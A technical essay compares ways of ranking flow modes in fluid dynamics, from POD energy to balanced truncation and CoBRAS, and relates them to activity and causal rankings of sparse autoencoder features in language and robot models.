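To prove this, let wⱼ be the squared length of the projection of mode φⱼ onto an arbitrary r-dimensional subspace. The subspace captures energy Σ wⱼλⱼ. Each wⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most r. The captured energy is therefore largest when wⱼ is 1 for the r modes with the highest energy and 0 for the rest, as it is for the subspace spanned by the first r modes.

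The guarantee covers only the snapshots supplied. Taira and colleagues warn that if a disturbance pushes the cylinder wake away from its regular pattern, the old modes may no longer be optimal and the user may need more of them. Callaham, Loiseau and Brunton (2022) point out in *Multiscale model reduction for incompressible flows* that the guarantee also does not account for time.

The variable with the most energy can be useless for prediction. Suppose that at every step a variable y takes a fresh random value with variance 1, and a variable x takes ten times the previous value of y. Then x has a variance of 100, and x and y are uncorrelated at any given instant, so POD ranks x first, with 99% of the energy. But the next value of x is exactly ten times the current value of y, and the current value of x doesn't help predict it.

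### The cylinder wake and the shift mode

At a Reynolds number of 100, the cylinder wake has an unstable steady solution. A small disturbance grows into regular vortex shedding and then stops growing, leaving a repeating motion called a limit cycle. Researchers usually compute POD modes from snapshots collected after the flow has reached the limit cycle.

Protas, Noack and Östh (2014), in *Optimal Nonlinear Eddy Viscosity in Galerkin Models of Turbulent Flows*, show how a model of this flow built from its most energetic modes can fail. Two POD modes hold about 95% of the fluctuation energy, but Galerkin projection onto them gives an oscillator whose amplitude grows at a constant rate of 0.0073 per unit of dimensionless time. According to a fit to the full simulation, the true rate starts at 0.151 and falls to zero at the limit cycle. Early in the transient, a disturbance in the real flow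 takes about 15 time units, or roughly two oscillations, to grow tenfold. In the model it takes about 315 time units, or 54 oscillations. Nothing in the model stops the growth, so the amplitude eventually passes that of the limit cycle and keeps rising.

Adding more POD modes does not fully solve this. *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (Schlegel and Noack, 2013) examines a model with eight modes, which capture nearly all the fluctuation energy. The model reproduces the shedding when it starts near the limit cycle, but its solutions go to infinity from some starting points further away.

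These models have no way to represent changes in the mean flow. As the vortices grow, they alter the mean flow through the quadratic term in the Navier–Stokes equations, and it then feeds them less energy. This adjustment is already complete on the limit cycle, so snapshots taken there contain almost no variance from it, and POD does not produce a mode for it. In 2003, Noack and colleagues identified this as the cause of the failure and added the missing direction by hand as a shift mode, which is the mean flow minus the steady solution, scaled to unit length.

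Schlegel and Noack give a minimal model of the mechanism. Let r be the amplitude of the shedding, s the amplitude of the shift mode and μ the growth rate at the steady solution. In suitable units,

dr/dt = (μ − s)r

ds/dt = r² − s

At the steady solution s is zero, so a small disturbance grows at the rate μ. As r increases it raises s, which slows the growth of r, until they settle at s = μ and r = √μ. Without a shift mode, s cannot change. The shedding then grows forever if s is fixed at 0, but neither grows nor decays, whatever its size, if s is fixed at μ, its value on the limit cycle. A POD model built around the mean flow of the limit cycle is close to the second case, which explains why its growth rate of 0.0073 is near zero.

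Schlegel and Noack also test whether the larger models stay bounded. The quadratic terms in these models only move energy between modes, so they drop out of the total energy balance. They look for a point m in the space of amplitudes such that every sufficiently distant solution moves closer to m. This happens if a symmetric matrix built from the model's coefficients and m has only negative eigenvalues. For the eight-mode model, they searched a box almost a hundred times the size of the limit cycle and found no such point. After adding the shift mode as a ninth mode and expanding around the steady solution instead of the mean, they found suitable points along the shift direction. The nine-mode model therefore stays bounded from every starting point.

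Callaham and colleagues note that the shift mode requires the unstable steady solution, which experiments generally cannot provide. Protas and colleagues try another remedy, an artificial viscosity that depends on the fluctuation energy. To match the wake's true growth rate, this viscosity has to be negative at low energy, which speeds up the transient, and positive at high energy, which stops the growth.

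Discarding low-energy modes is also risky in turbulent flows, where large structures draw energy from the mean flow and small ones dissipate most of it. A model that keeps only the energetic modes dissipates too little energy, so its fluctuations become too strong. For the wake of a simplified car body at a Reynolds number of 300,000, even 100 POD modes hold less than half the energy. Low-energy modes can also matter in simpler flows, for example in the growth of disturbances in a channel flow.

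### When the user cares about one quantity

The cylinder wake is an example about prediction, but energy can also be the wrong criterion for reconstruction. In *Towards a Simplified Dynamic Wake Model Using POD Analysis*, Bastine, Witha and colleagues (2015) simulated the wake of a wind turbine with a rotor 100 metres across. They recorded the streamwise velocity on a vertical plane 400 metres downstream, twice a second for more than three hours. Before computing the modes, they isolated the wake by subtracting the average flow without a turbine and setting weak velocity deficits to zero.

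It takes around 100 modes to recover 80% of the energy in these data. But an engineer mainly wants to know how the wake would affect a second turbine standing in it, so Bastine and colleagues calculated four quantities for a virtual turbine, including the average wind speed over its rotor, the energy flux through the rotor and a measure of the torque twisting it about the vertical axis. They compared the fluctuations in each quantity with the fluctuations obtained from a few modes.

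For the average speed and the energy flux, the relative error was above 80% with two modes and fell below 20% with a third. For the torque, one mode brought the error below 20%. Modes 1, 6 and 10 together followed the torque better than modes 1, 2 and 3.

The shapes of the modes explain most of this. The amplitude of mode 1 correlates with the wake's horizontal position (0.84), and a wake that has moved to one side slows the wind on that side of the rotor, which twists the rotor. Mode 2 correlates with the wake's vertical position (0.81), so it mainly produces torque about a horizontal axis. Mode 3 follows the overall strength of the velocity deficit, which affects the average speed much more than the imbalance between left and right.

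Bastine and colleagues selected modes 6 and 10 because the torque error dropped sharply when each was added. They describe such drops as only a first indication of importance, since most of the quantities of interest are nonlinear. The energy order still has some use here, since three of the hundred or so modes already capture the basic behaviour of all four quantities. The sudden improvement at mode 3 disappears without the preprocessing step that removes weak deficits.

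### Activity scores for SAE features

SAE researchers measure a feature's activity in several ways. Firing frequency is the share of tokens on which the feature's activation is above zero. Mean and maximum activation are taken over the same tokens. The measure closest to POD energy is the mean squared activation multiplied by the squared length of the decoder direction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) averages a feature's three largest activations in a text, which is steadier than using the maximum alone, and ranks the result against the rest of the dictionary. It scores selectivity and steering separately.

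These scores can produce very different rankings. Suppose feature A fires on half of all tokens with a strength of 1, and feature B fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 20. Both decoder directions have unit length.

| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 50% | 1% |
| Mean activation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean squared activation | 0.5 | 4 |
| Maximum activation | 1 | 20 |

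The first two scores put A ahead, and the other two put B ahead. Every score except frequency depends on the length of the decoder direction. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a feature's encoder weights and offset by ten and dividing its decoder direction by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the reconstruction. Users therefore have to fix the lengths, usually at 1, before they compare activations.

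### Why there is no energy spectrum for features

A POD spectrum divides the total energy into separate shares. For two features with unit decoder directions whose inner product is c, the mean squared length of their combined contribution is

E[z₁²] + E[z₂²] + 2c E[z₁z₂]

where E denotes an average over tokens. In POD the last term vanishes for two reasons: the directions are orthogonal, and the amplitudes are uncorrelated. SAE training enforces neither condition.

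In the earlier example with c = 0.6 and both features active at strength 1, the total energy was 3.2. There are two natural ways to measure one feature's contribution. The first is the squared error from removing that feature, which is 1 for each feature. These errors add up to 2, less than the total. The second is the energy that the feature's direction can capture alone. The inner product of the combined vector with either direction is 1.6, so each direction captures 2.56. These energies add up to 5.12, more than the total. If the directions are orthogonal, both measures give 1 for each feature and the total is 2, as in POD.

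With c = −0.6, the total is 0.8, but removing either feature causes an error of 1, which is 125% of that total. So an SAE has no exact counterpart to the POD energy spectrum. A user can still compute how much removing a feature lowers the variance explained, or how much adding one to a given set raises it, but these numbers depend on which other features are present.

The cross term vanishes if two features never fire together, even when their directions overlap. Sparsity therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature. Roughly a fifth of the overlapping pairs in their broader analysis fired at largely separate positions, so the energies of the two features in each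 of those pairs would nearly add.

### Are the most active features the clearest?

Zhang and Wang also tested whether dominant features are easier to understand. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. For each feature, one language model wrote an explanation from examples that activated it strongly. Another model received the explanation and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank them by activation. Random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six.

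The average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small and depends on the type of SAE. In TopK SAEs, the dominant features scored 5.1 percentage points lower. In JumpReLU and gated SAEs, they scored slightly higher, but the differences were not significant. A feature's share of activation measures only its activity, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. Their result shows that the features at the top of an activity ranking are, if anything, slightly harder to interpret than the rest.

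Features that fire on a large share of tokens raise a more basic doubt, because SAE training is supposed to produce sparse features. Some researchers have treated them as faults and added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) tested whether they come from the training method or from the language model. They removed the subspace spanned by the directions of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the remaining activations. The new SAE learned far fewer frequently firing features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE learned frequent ones again. Longer training did not reduce the number of frequent features.

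Many of these features come in opposite pairs, with nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder directions. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have such a partner. This is probably because SAE activations, unlike POD amplitudes, cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of one line. An activity ranking then lists the same line twice. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction whose huge variance caused problems in the previous section.

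Sun and colleagues also found that some of the features track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the end of the network, raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and these make up 20% of the frequent features at layer 25. Removing one opposite pair made the model's predictions less uncertain. The meaning of other pairs seems to depend on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along several such pairs moved the output towards the topic each feature had marked in the same passage, but judges could rarely match the output to examples from other passages.

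High frequency is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature, although Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. High frequency is also a poor reason to expect a large effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found that rarely firing features were more often causal than frequent ones in three types of SAE, but less often causal in TopK SAEs. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found that frequency predicted nothing after accounting for the size of the edit.

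### Four rankings tested on robots

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) directly compares activity with another criterion for ranking features. It studies two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA produces movements as discrete tokens, while π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a separate action expert that produces continuous movements. The paper tests both on simulated manipulation tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of tasks.

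Jin and colleagues first identified important moments without using the SAE. They found the points needed to approximate the path of the robot's hand with straight segments, and grouped similar points within each task. They kept groups that appeared in at least half of the attempts, such as a grasp or a release. They then ranked features in four ways:

- Event-aligned ranking looks for a change in activation around an event, in the form of a spike, a step up or a step down. It subtracts the average activation in the window first, so a feature that is merely strong throughout gets no credit.
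- Window-mean ranking uses the average activation around events.
- Task-mean ranking uses the average activation over whole tasks.
- Random ranking draws from features that fire at least once and that the other methods did not select.

They took the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5, set them to zero one at a time, and had the robot attempt the tasks again each time. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

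| Part of the network | Success with no edit | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned features did more than four times as much damage as the most active ones, and the two sets overlapped by only 5%. Window-mean and task-mean rankings overlapped by 95%, which suggests that features active around an event are mostly active all the time. Restricting an activity score to important moments therefore added almost nothing, whereas measuring how the activation changed did help.

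In the action expert, by contrast, zeroing features from any of the three scored rankings nearly always reduced success to zero. At the last layer tested, success fell slightly more with features from the activity rankings than with those from the event-aligned one, perhaps partly because zeroing a strongly active feature makes a larger edit. In the backbone, no ranking yielded a single feature that mattered much. The evidence that event-aligned ranking works better therefore comes from one layer of one network, where the top three features caused nearly all of the drop in success.

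Success rate is also a coarse measure. Event-selected features damaged other tasks about as much as the tasks they came from, so they probably serve movements that many tasks share. When Jin and colleagues amplified features in the action expert instead, one of the randomly chosen features made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and the robot still completed all 30 trials. So a feature that no ranking had selected could be useful for steering.

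### An SAE on a fluid simulation

Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a neural network that predicts the flow around a cylinder. The network is a fast substitute for a conventional computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solver. It stores a vector of 128 numbers at each point of a mesh covering the flow, and the SAE turns each vector into 1,024 features.

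Hu and Liu ranked the features by the variance of their activations, by their mean absolute activation and by entropy, which is high when a feature's activations are spread over many different values. They applied each score both to the whole simulation and to individual snapshots. Under variance and mean absolute activation, most of the top 50 features for the whole simulation stayed important from one snapshot to the next, and the overlap between the overall and snapshot rankings rose and fell in time with the vortex shedding. The set of top features by entropy changed more between snapshots.

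To test the selections, they added up the chosen features' activations at every mesh point and compared the highest-scoring points with the 10% of points where the fluid rotated fastest. When they ranked features by variance or mean activation, 70% of the selected points fell in this region, compared with 64% for entropy, 57% for principal components and 10% for random points. Choosing the points with the longest vectors, which needs no SAE, matched entropy at 64%.

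The result supports activity ranking as a way to locate vortices in the network's internal state. Hu and Liu did not ablate the features, so it is unknown whether the network uses them to predict the flow. The cylinder wake is a good reason not to assume that it does, since the change in mean flow that controls the vortices' growth hardly varies once shedding is regular.

### When activity is the right criterion

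Energy is the right criterion for compressing flow data, because keeping the most energetic modes minimises the reconstruction error, which is what the user cares about. Suppose each of the 325 snapshots in Taira and colleagues' cylinder wake contained 100,000 numbers. Storing the mean, eight modes and their amplitudes would take about 900,000 numbers instead of 32.5 million, and would lose only 0.03% of the fluctuation energy. A TopK encoder already does something similar for each token by keeping only the k largest activations.

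Activity is also the right criterion for describing a dataset, because finding the common structures in a flow, or the common features in a collection of legal documents, means measuring their frequency or strength. The ranking applies only to that dataset. A feature for French text will rank near the bottom on an English corpus, however important it is when the model processes French.

For finding which features affect a model's output, activity is useful mainly as a first filter. Setting a feature to zero has no effect on a prompt where it never fires, so the user can skip that test without running the model. For steering, the same filter can exclude useful features, because steering can activate a feature that was inactive on the prompt.

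## Ranking flow modes by variance and sensitivity together

Ranking modes by energy can miss a weak mode that the flow amplifies or that strongly affects the quantity the user wants to predict. Balanced truncation, a method from control theory, ranks directions by variance and sensitivity together. Fluid dynamicists have adapted it to flows with more than 100,000 variables.

### How a weak disturbance grows

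The usual test of a steady flow's stability is to linearise the Navier–Stokes equations around it and compute the eigenvalues. If they all have negative real parts, every small disturbance eventually dies out. Pipe flow passes this test yet can become turbulent, and *Beyond optimal disturbances* (2023) recounts that attempts to explain this with eigenvalues failed. Eigenvalues describe only the long-run behaviour of a disturbance, which can grow a great deal before it dies out.

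This happens in shear flows, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. A weak vortex aligned with the stream carries slow fluid away from the wall and fast fluid towards it. This creates long streaks, alternately slow and fast, which soon hold far more energy than the vortex. Fluid dynamicists call this the lift-up effect. According to *The lift-up effect* (2014), the largest transient growth in parallel shear flows comes from disturbances that do not vary along the stream.

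Two equations are enough to reproduce it. Let v be the strength of the vortex and η the strength of the streaks:

dv/dt = −0.02v

dη/dt = v − 0.01η

The vortex and the streaks would each decay if left alone, but the vortex feeds the streaks. Starting from v = 1 and η = 0, the streaks reach a strength of 25 at t = 69, when the vortex has fallen to 0.25. The energy v² + η² is then 625 times its initial value, and both the vortex and the streaks die out afterward.

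The eigenvalues are −0.01 and −0.02, and the eigenvectors, written as (v, η), are (0, 1) and (1, −100), which lie within 0.6 degrees of the same line. The starting state (1, 0) is the sum of (0, 100) and (1, −100), two large vectors that almost cancel. They decay at different rates, so after a while they no longer cancel and the streaks appear. A matrix whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal is called non-normal, and only a non-normal matrix can produce growth when all its eigenvalues are negative.

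Replacing the decay rates with 2/R and 1/R gives a peak energy of about R²/16 at a time of 0.69R. Real shear flows scale the same way. *Beyond optimal disturbances* cites calculations for channels, pipes and boundary layers in which the largest possible growth rises with the square of the Reynolds number and the time to reach it rises linearly.

Users find the largest possible growth by computing the matrix e^(At), which carries a disturbance forward by a time t. Its leading singular value is the greatest factor by which any disturbance can grow in that time, and the matching right singular vector is the disturbance that grows most. *Extracting dominant dynamics about unsteady base flows* (2025) describes this maximum as an envelope that no disturbance can cross. Most disturbances stay well below it, so the user also needs to know which ones occur.

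In the example, the vortex holds only 0.03% of the energy summed over the episode. A model that keeps η and drops v stays at zero. The shift mode of the cylinder wake was also a low-variance direction that controlled growth, but its effect was nonlinear. Here a linear model is enough to show the problem.

### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation applies to a stable linear system with inputs u and outputs y:

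dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

The inputs might be gusts or an actuator, and the outputs are whatever the user wants to measure or predict. *Nonlinear Balanced Truncation Model Reduction Through Scalable Taylor Series* (Corbin and Kramer, 2026) traces the idea to Kalman, who studied the smallest system that has a given relation between inputs and outputs. Moore extended this in 1981 by discarding directions that contribute very little as well as those that contribute nothing.

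The method begins with two matrices called Gramians, where the integrals run from zero to infinity:

W_c = ∫ e^(At) BBᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt

W_o = ∫ e^(Aᵀt) CᵀC e^(At) dt

The controllability Gramian W_c measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction. Its diagonal entries are the total energy of each variable after a brief pulse at the input, and POD of those responses would use the same matrix. The observability Gramian W_o measures how strongly each state influences later output. If the system starts at x and receives no further input, the total squared output is xᵀW_ox.

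If the input in the two-variable example acts on the vortex and the output is the strength of the streaks, the diagonal entries are as follows.

| Variable | Controllability | Observability |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex, v | 25 | 83,333 |
| Streaks, η | 83,333 | 50 |

The streaks are much easier to excite, but the vortex has far more influence on the later output. POD sees only the first column.

The Gramians' entries depend on the units. Changing coordinates with x = Tz turns the Gramians into T⁻¹W_cT⁻ᵀ and TᵀW_oT, so stretching an axis raises one measure and lowers the other. Balanced truncation chooses T so that both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, whose entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the Hankel singular values. Each direction is then as observable as it is controllable, so one number gives its rank. The user keeps the first r coordinates and drops the rest.

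Under the same change of coordinates, the product W_cW_o becomes T⁻¹W_cW_oT, which has the same eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the squares of the Hankel singular values σⱼ, so the σⱼ don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the example, the σⱼ are 2,968 and 468.

They also limit the error before anyone has run the reduced model. Let the error be the largest ratio, over all inputs, between the size of the output error and the size of the input. It satisfies

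σᵣ₊₁ ≤ error ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + σᵣ₊₂ + … + σₙ)

The lower bound applies to any linear model with r states, whatever method produced it. In the example, the one-state balanced model has an error between 468 and 936. A steady input of 1 produces streaks of strength 5,000, so this error is at most 19% of the system's largest response. A model that keeps only the streaks has an error of 100%, because in that model the input never reaches them. The balanced model is also stable whenever σᵣ > σᵣ₊₁.

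Ilak and Rowley (2007), in *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition*, give a short proof that the inner product chosen for the state does not affect the result. Under an inner product xᵀQy, the two Gramians become W_cQ and Q⁻¹W_o, and Q cancels in their product, W_cQQ⁻¹W_o. The inner products for inputs and outputs do affect the result, so the user has to decide how to weigh an error in one output against an error in another.

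### Balanced POD

A Gramian for a flow with 133,120 variables would have 17.7 billion entries. Balanced POD, which Rowley developed, approximates the leading balanced directions from snapshots without forming either Gramian:

1. Apply a pulse at each input, simulate the linearised flow, and store the snapshots as the columns of X, weighted by their time intervals. Then XXᵀ approximates W_c.
2. Start the adjoint equations from each output and store those snapshots as the columns of Y. Then YYᵀ approximates W_o.
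3. Compute the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal of Σ approximates the Hankel singular values.
4. Form the balancing modes Φ = XVΣ^(−½) and the adjoint modes Ψ = YUΣ^(−½), and keep the first r of each.

With 1,000 snapshots of each kind, YᵀX has only a million entries. Each entry is the inner product of a state the flow reaches and a direction an output is sensitive to, so it is large only when the two align.

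POD uses the same vector to measure a mode's amplitude and to rebuild the flow from it. Balanced POD uses two. The amplitude is zⱼ = ψⱼᵀx, the inner product with the adjoint mode, and the reconstruction adds up zⱼφⱼ. The two sets satisfy ΨᵀΦ = I, which means that each adjoint mode picks out one balancing mode and ignores the others. The reduced-order model is

dz/dt = ΨᵀAΦz + ΨᵀBu

An SAE's encoder and decoder also use different vectors, but unlike the adjoint modes, neither set contains information about later effects.

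Each output needs its own adjoint simulation, so using the whole flow field as the output requires one simulation for every number in the field. Ilak and Rowley avoid this by projecting the output onto its leading POD modes, so that ten modes need only ten adjoint simulations. The method therefore uses energy only to choose which parts of the output to predict. Compressing each Gramian separately before balancing would be a mistake, because a direction that the inputs barely excite can still strongly affect the output.

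### A channel flow with 133,120 variables

Ilak and Rowley tested balanced POD on the flow between two parallel walls at a Reynolds number of 2,000. This flow is linearly stable up to a Reynolds number of about 5,772, so any growth is transient. They disturbed the fluid with a small patch of force in the middle of the channel and simulated the linearised equations on a 32 × 65 × 32 grid, with two variables at each point. The disturbance developed into long streaks whose energy peaked at t = 160. By t = 1,200 the energy had fallen to about 1.5% of its initial value.

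The first five POD modes hold 99.72% of the energy and the first ten hold 99.9%. Modes 1 to 3 do not vary along the stream, while modes 4 and 5 form a travelling wave. A model with the first three modes misses the growth, and adding modes 4 to 9 barely changes its behaviour. Adding mode 10 makes a large difference, although it holds just 0.025% of the energy. A model with modes 1, 2, 3 and 10 performs as well as one with all ten. Modes 11 to 16 add little, but mode 17, with 0.0074% of the energy, improves the model again.

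Ilak and Rowley identified these modes only after examining the whole set closely, a search that balanced POD did not need. The first three balanced POD modes reproduced the rise and fall of the energy well, except for a short initial period. Over the whole response, POD needed about 30 modes to match balanced POD with ten projected outputs. Beyond that point POD did better, because the projection limits the accuracy of the balanced models.

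The POD models also had false resonances. With few modes, some of their eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, which produced high, narrow peaks at frequencies where the flow's true response has none. The true response has two small peaks near a frequency of 1. POD needed all of modes 1 to 17 to reproduce them, and the false peaks remained. Six balanced modes captured the larger true peak, and ten captured both.

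The difference was clearer when the Reynolds number changed. The viscous term is proportional to 1/Re, so a model built at one Reynolds number can be run at another. A 17-mode POD model built at 2,000 was barely stable at 2,500 and unstable at 3,000. A POD model with only modes 1, 2, 3, 10 and 17 remained stable at 3,000 but predicted large energy peaks that decayed very slowly. The three-mode balanced model stayed close to the simulation. In a separate test with a wavelike disturbance, a 12-mode POD model built at 1,000 was unstable at 2,000, but the balanced model remained stable.

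Ilak and Rowley had so far compared their models only with linearised simulations. A real disturbance may grow large enough for nonlinear effects to matter, especially at higher Reynolds numbers.

In balanced POD, a travelling wave requires two modes with equal Hankel singular values, and keeping only one of them makes the model worse. With ten projected outputs, modes 4, 5 and 6 had equal values, and a five-mode model was less accurate than a four-mode one. It is therefore better to truncate the model where the values drop clearly.

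### The same modes with a different projection

The models differ because balanced POD measures the amplitudes with adjoint modes, not because it finds better patterns. Ilak and Rowley found that the first three POD modes and the first three balancing modes span almost the same space.

In the two-variable example, the first balancing mode is proportional to (1, 64), which is almost pure streaks and looks much like the first POD mode. The first adjoint mode is proportional to (1, 0.026), which is almost pure vortex. The balanced model therefore uses the adjoint mode to detect the vortex and represents it by the streaks the vortex will cause.

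The same balancing mode can give a fair one-mode model or an unstable one, depending on the projection. With the adjoint projection, the model starts with streaks of strength 24 and decays slowly. Its peak comes too early but is nearly the right size, and at t = 200 the model gives 10.7 where the true value is 11.7. With an orthogonal projection, as in POD, the model starts at 0.016 and grows forever, at a rate of 0.0056 per unit of time.

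The adjoint projection turns a vortex of strength 1 into streaks of strength 24, which an orthogonal projection could not do because it never makes a vector longer. Ilak and Rowley saw the same effect in the channel. The initial disturbance had only a small projection onto the leading POD modes, but its projection onto the first several balancing modes was longer than the disturbance itself.

Non-normality may also explain the false resonances. Taira and colleagues point out that small changes to a non-normal matrix can move its eigenvalues far. In the example, adding a feedback term slightly larger than 0.0002η to the equation for the vortex makes the system unstable. Truncation also changes the equations, so it can easily push an eigenvalue towards instability.

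### Extending the method to nonlinear flows

Balanced POD uses equations linearised around a steady flow, so its models can fail once a disturbance has grown large. Scherpen extended balanced truncation to nonlinear systems in 1993, but her method requires solving difficult partial differential equations over the whole state space. Corbin and Kramer approximate the solutions with polynomials, for systems with up to 768 variables. Their approximations hold only in a region of unknown size around the steady state, and the theory requires all the Hankel singular values to be nonzero and distinct.

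Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, replace the two Gramians with averages over recorded trajectories. They call their method CoBRAS, for covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots. Let F be the function that takes the current state to the outputs over the next L time steps. The two averages are

W_x = E[xxᵀ]

W_g = E[∇F ∇Fᵀ]

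W_x contains the variance of the states and W_g the sensitivity of the future outputs. The method looks for the projection P of rank r that minimises

Tr[W_g(I − P)W_x(I − P)ᵀ]

This is the mean squared size of the part of the state that P discards, weighted by how much the future outputs depend on it. If the states have a Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the inputs, the mean squared error of the best prediction of F from the r retained coordinates is at most this quantity.

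The solution has the same form as balanced POD. With sampled states in X and sampled gradients in Y, each divided by the square root of the number of samples, we compute the singular values and modes of YᵀX as before. The smallest possible value of the expression above is σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …, the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. Each gradient sample can use a random combination of outputs instead of covering every output separately, because the average is the same. Ameh and Otto (2026), in *Balanced Active Subspaces for Optimal Control via Trajectory Optimization*, note that CoBRAS gives the same result as balanced POD for linear systems driven by white noise.

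### An example with three coordinates

In one example, three independent coordinates each have a mean of zero, and each feeds its own output. A coordinate's sensitivity is the change in its output per unit change in the coordinate.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Sensitivity | Product | Share of energy | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% | 0.2% |
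| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.01% | 94% |

CoBRAS ranks the coordinates by the products, which are the singular values of YᵀX, so its order is the reverse of POD's. Keeping only the third coordinate leaves 6% of the output variance unexplained, while keeping only the first leaves 99.8%. The products do not depend on units. Measuring the third coordinate in units ten times smaller would change its standard deviation to 1 and its sensitivity to 2, but their product would still be 2.

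Ranking by sensitivity alone happens to give the same order here. But a fourth coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.001 and a sensitivity of 100 would rank first by sensitivity, while the product of the two would be only 0.1 because the coordinate hardly varies. Ameh and Otto describe a related weakness in modes computed from gradients alone, which may be unable to represent the states the system visits.

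The three products represent separate contributions only because the coordinates are independent and have separate outputs. If all three fed a single output, the singular value decomposition would combine them into one new coordinate that predicts that output exactly. Balanced methods construct new directions in this way, whereas someone ranking SAE features usually has to use the directions already in the dictionary.

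### Why samples of the output may not be enough

Otto and colleagues prove that recording many states and the outputs that follow cannot always replace computing gradients, even for a linear map. Suppose a linear map F takes n inputs, its output depends on only r directions of the input, and the user has s samples of x and F(x). If s is less than n, infinitely many r-dimensional subspaces fit the data, except in special cases. If s is at most n − r, two of these subspaces can be as far apart as any two r-dimensional subspaces can be.

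Suppose a system has three inputs and one output, and the output is 1 at the state (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (0, 0, 1). The output could be either the first coordinate or the second, since both fit the data perfectly. The sensitive directions for these two possibilities are at right angles. A single gradient of (1, 0, 0) would show that the output is the first coordinate.

For a flow with 100,000 variables and one sensitive direction, one gradient replaces 100,000 samples. More generally, r gradients of random combinations of outputs almost always span the r sensitive directions. The theorem assumes that the user knows nothing else about F. Knowing that only a few variables affect the output, for instance, could reduce the number of samples needed. Nonlinear maps need more than r gradients because the sensitive directions can change between states. Otto and colleagues argue that the number of gradients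 needed depends mainly on how quickly the sensitivities fall off and hardly at all on n. Backpropagation computes the same kind of gradient in a neural network, and attribution uses it to rank SAE features.

### Tests on a small system and a jet

Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2021), in *Optimizing Oblique Projections for Nonlinear Systems using Trajectories*, had introduced a slower method called TrOOP, which starts with some projection and improves it by gradient descent until the reduced model follows a set of training trajectories. They used it as a benchmark for CoBRAS, first on a system with three variables:

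dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 20x₁x₃ + u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 20x₂x₃ + u

dx₃/dt = −5x₃ + u

The output is the sum of the three variables. The variable x₃ decays fastest and has the least variance, but it multiplies the other two. The term 20x₁x₃ alone would raise x₁ about 55-fold if all three variables start at 1, but only about sevenfold if they start at 0.5. Linearising around zero removes this term, so ordinary balanced truncation cannot account for it. Two-coordinate CoBRAS models predicted 100 test responses about as accurately as TrOOP did.

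The second test was a round jet at a Reynolds number of 2,000, simulated with 100,000 variables. Pulses near the nozzle created disturbances that grew quickly as they travelled downstream and then left the simulated region. Otto and colleagues trained 40-mode models on 12 trajectories and tested them on 25 others.

| Method | Rebuilding known states | Predicting the flow |
|---|---|---|
| POD | Lowest error at nearly all times | Misses the growth |
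| Balanced POD | Fails once the flow departs from the linearised response | Captures the early growth, then blows up |
| CoBRAS | Better than POD until about t = 5, worse afterwards | Captures the early growth; later flow plausible but inaccurate |
| TrOOP, started from CoBRAS | Better than POD until about t = 5, worse afterwards | Much more accurate at later times |

POD reconstructs the jet best but fails to predict it, probably because its most energetic modes lie mostly downstream. Disturbances are already large there, but they start growing upstream.

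CoBRAS models made quantitatively accurate forecasts for only a short time, and their performance depended on the number of modes. Some sizes consistently worked well, while others predicted the growth correctly until about t = 15 and then blew up on some of the larger disturbances. Choosing the modes that CoBRAS ranks highest therefore does not guarantee a stable model. The modes were still a useful starting point for TrOOP, which got stuck in a poor solution when it started from POD but reached a much better one from CoBRAS.

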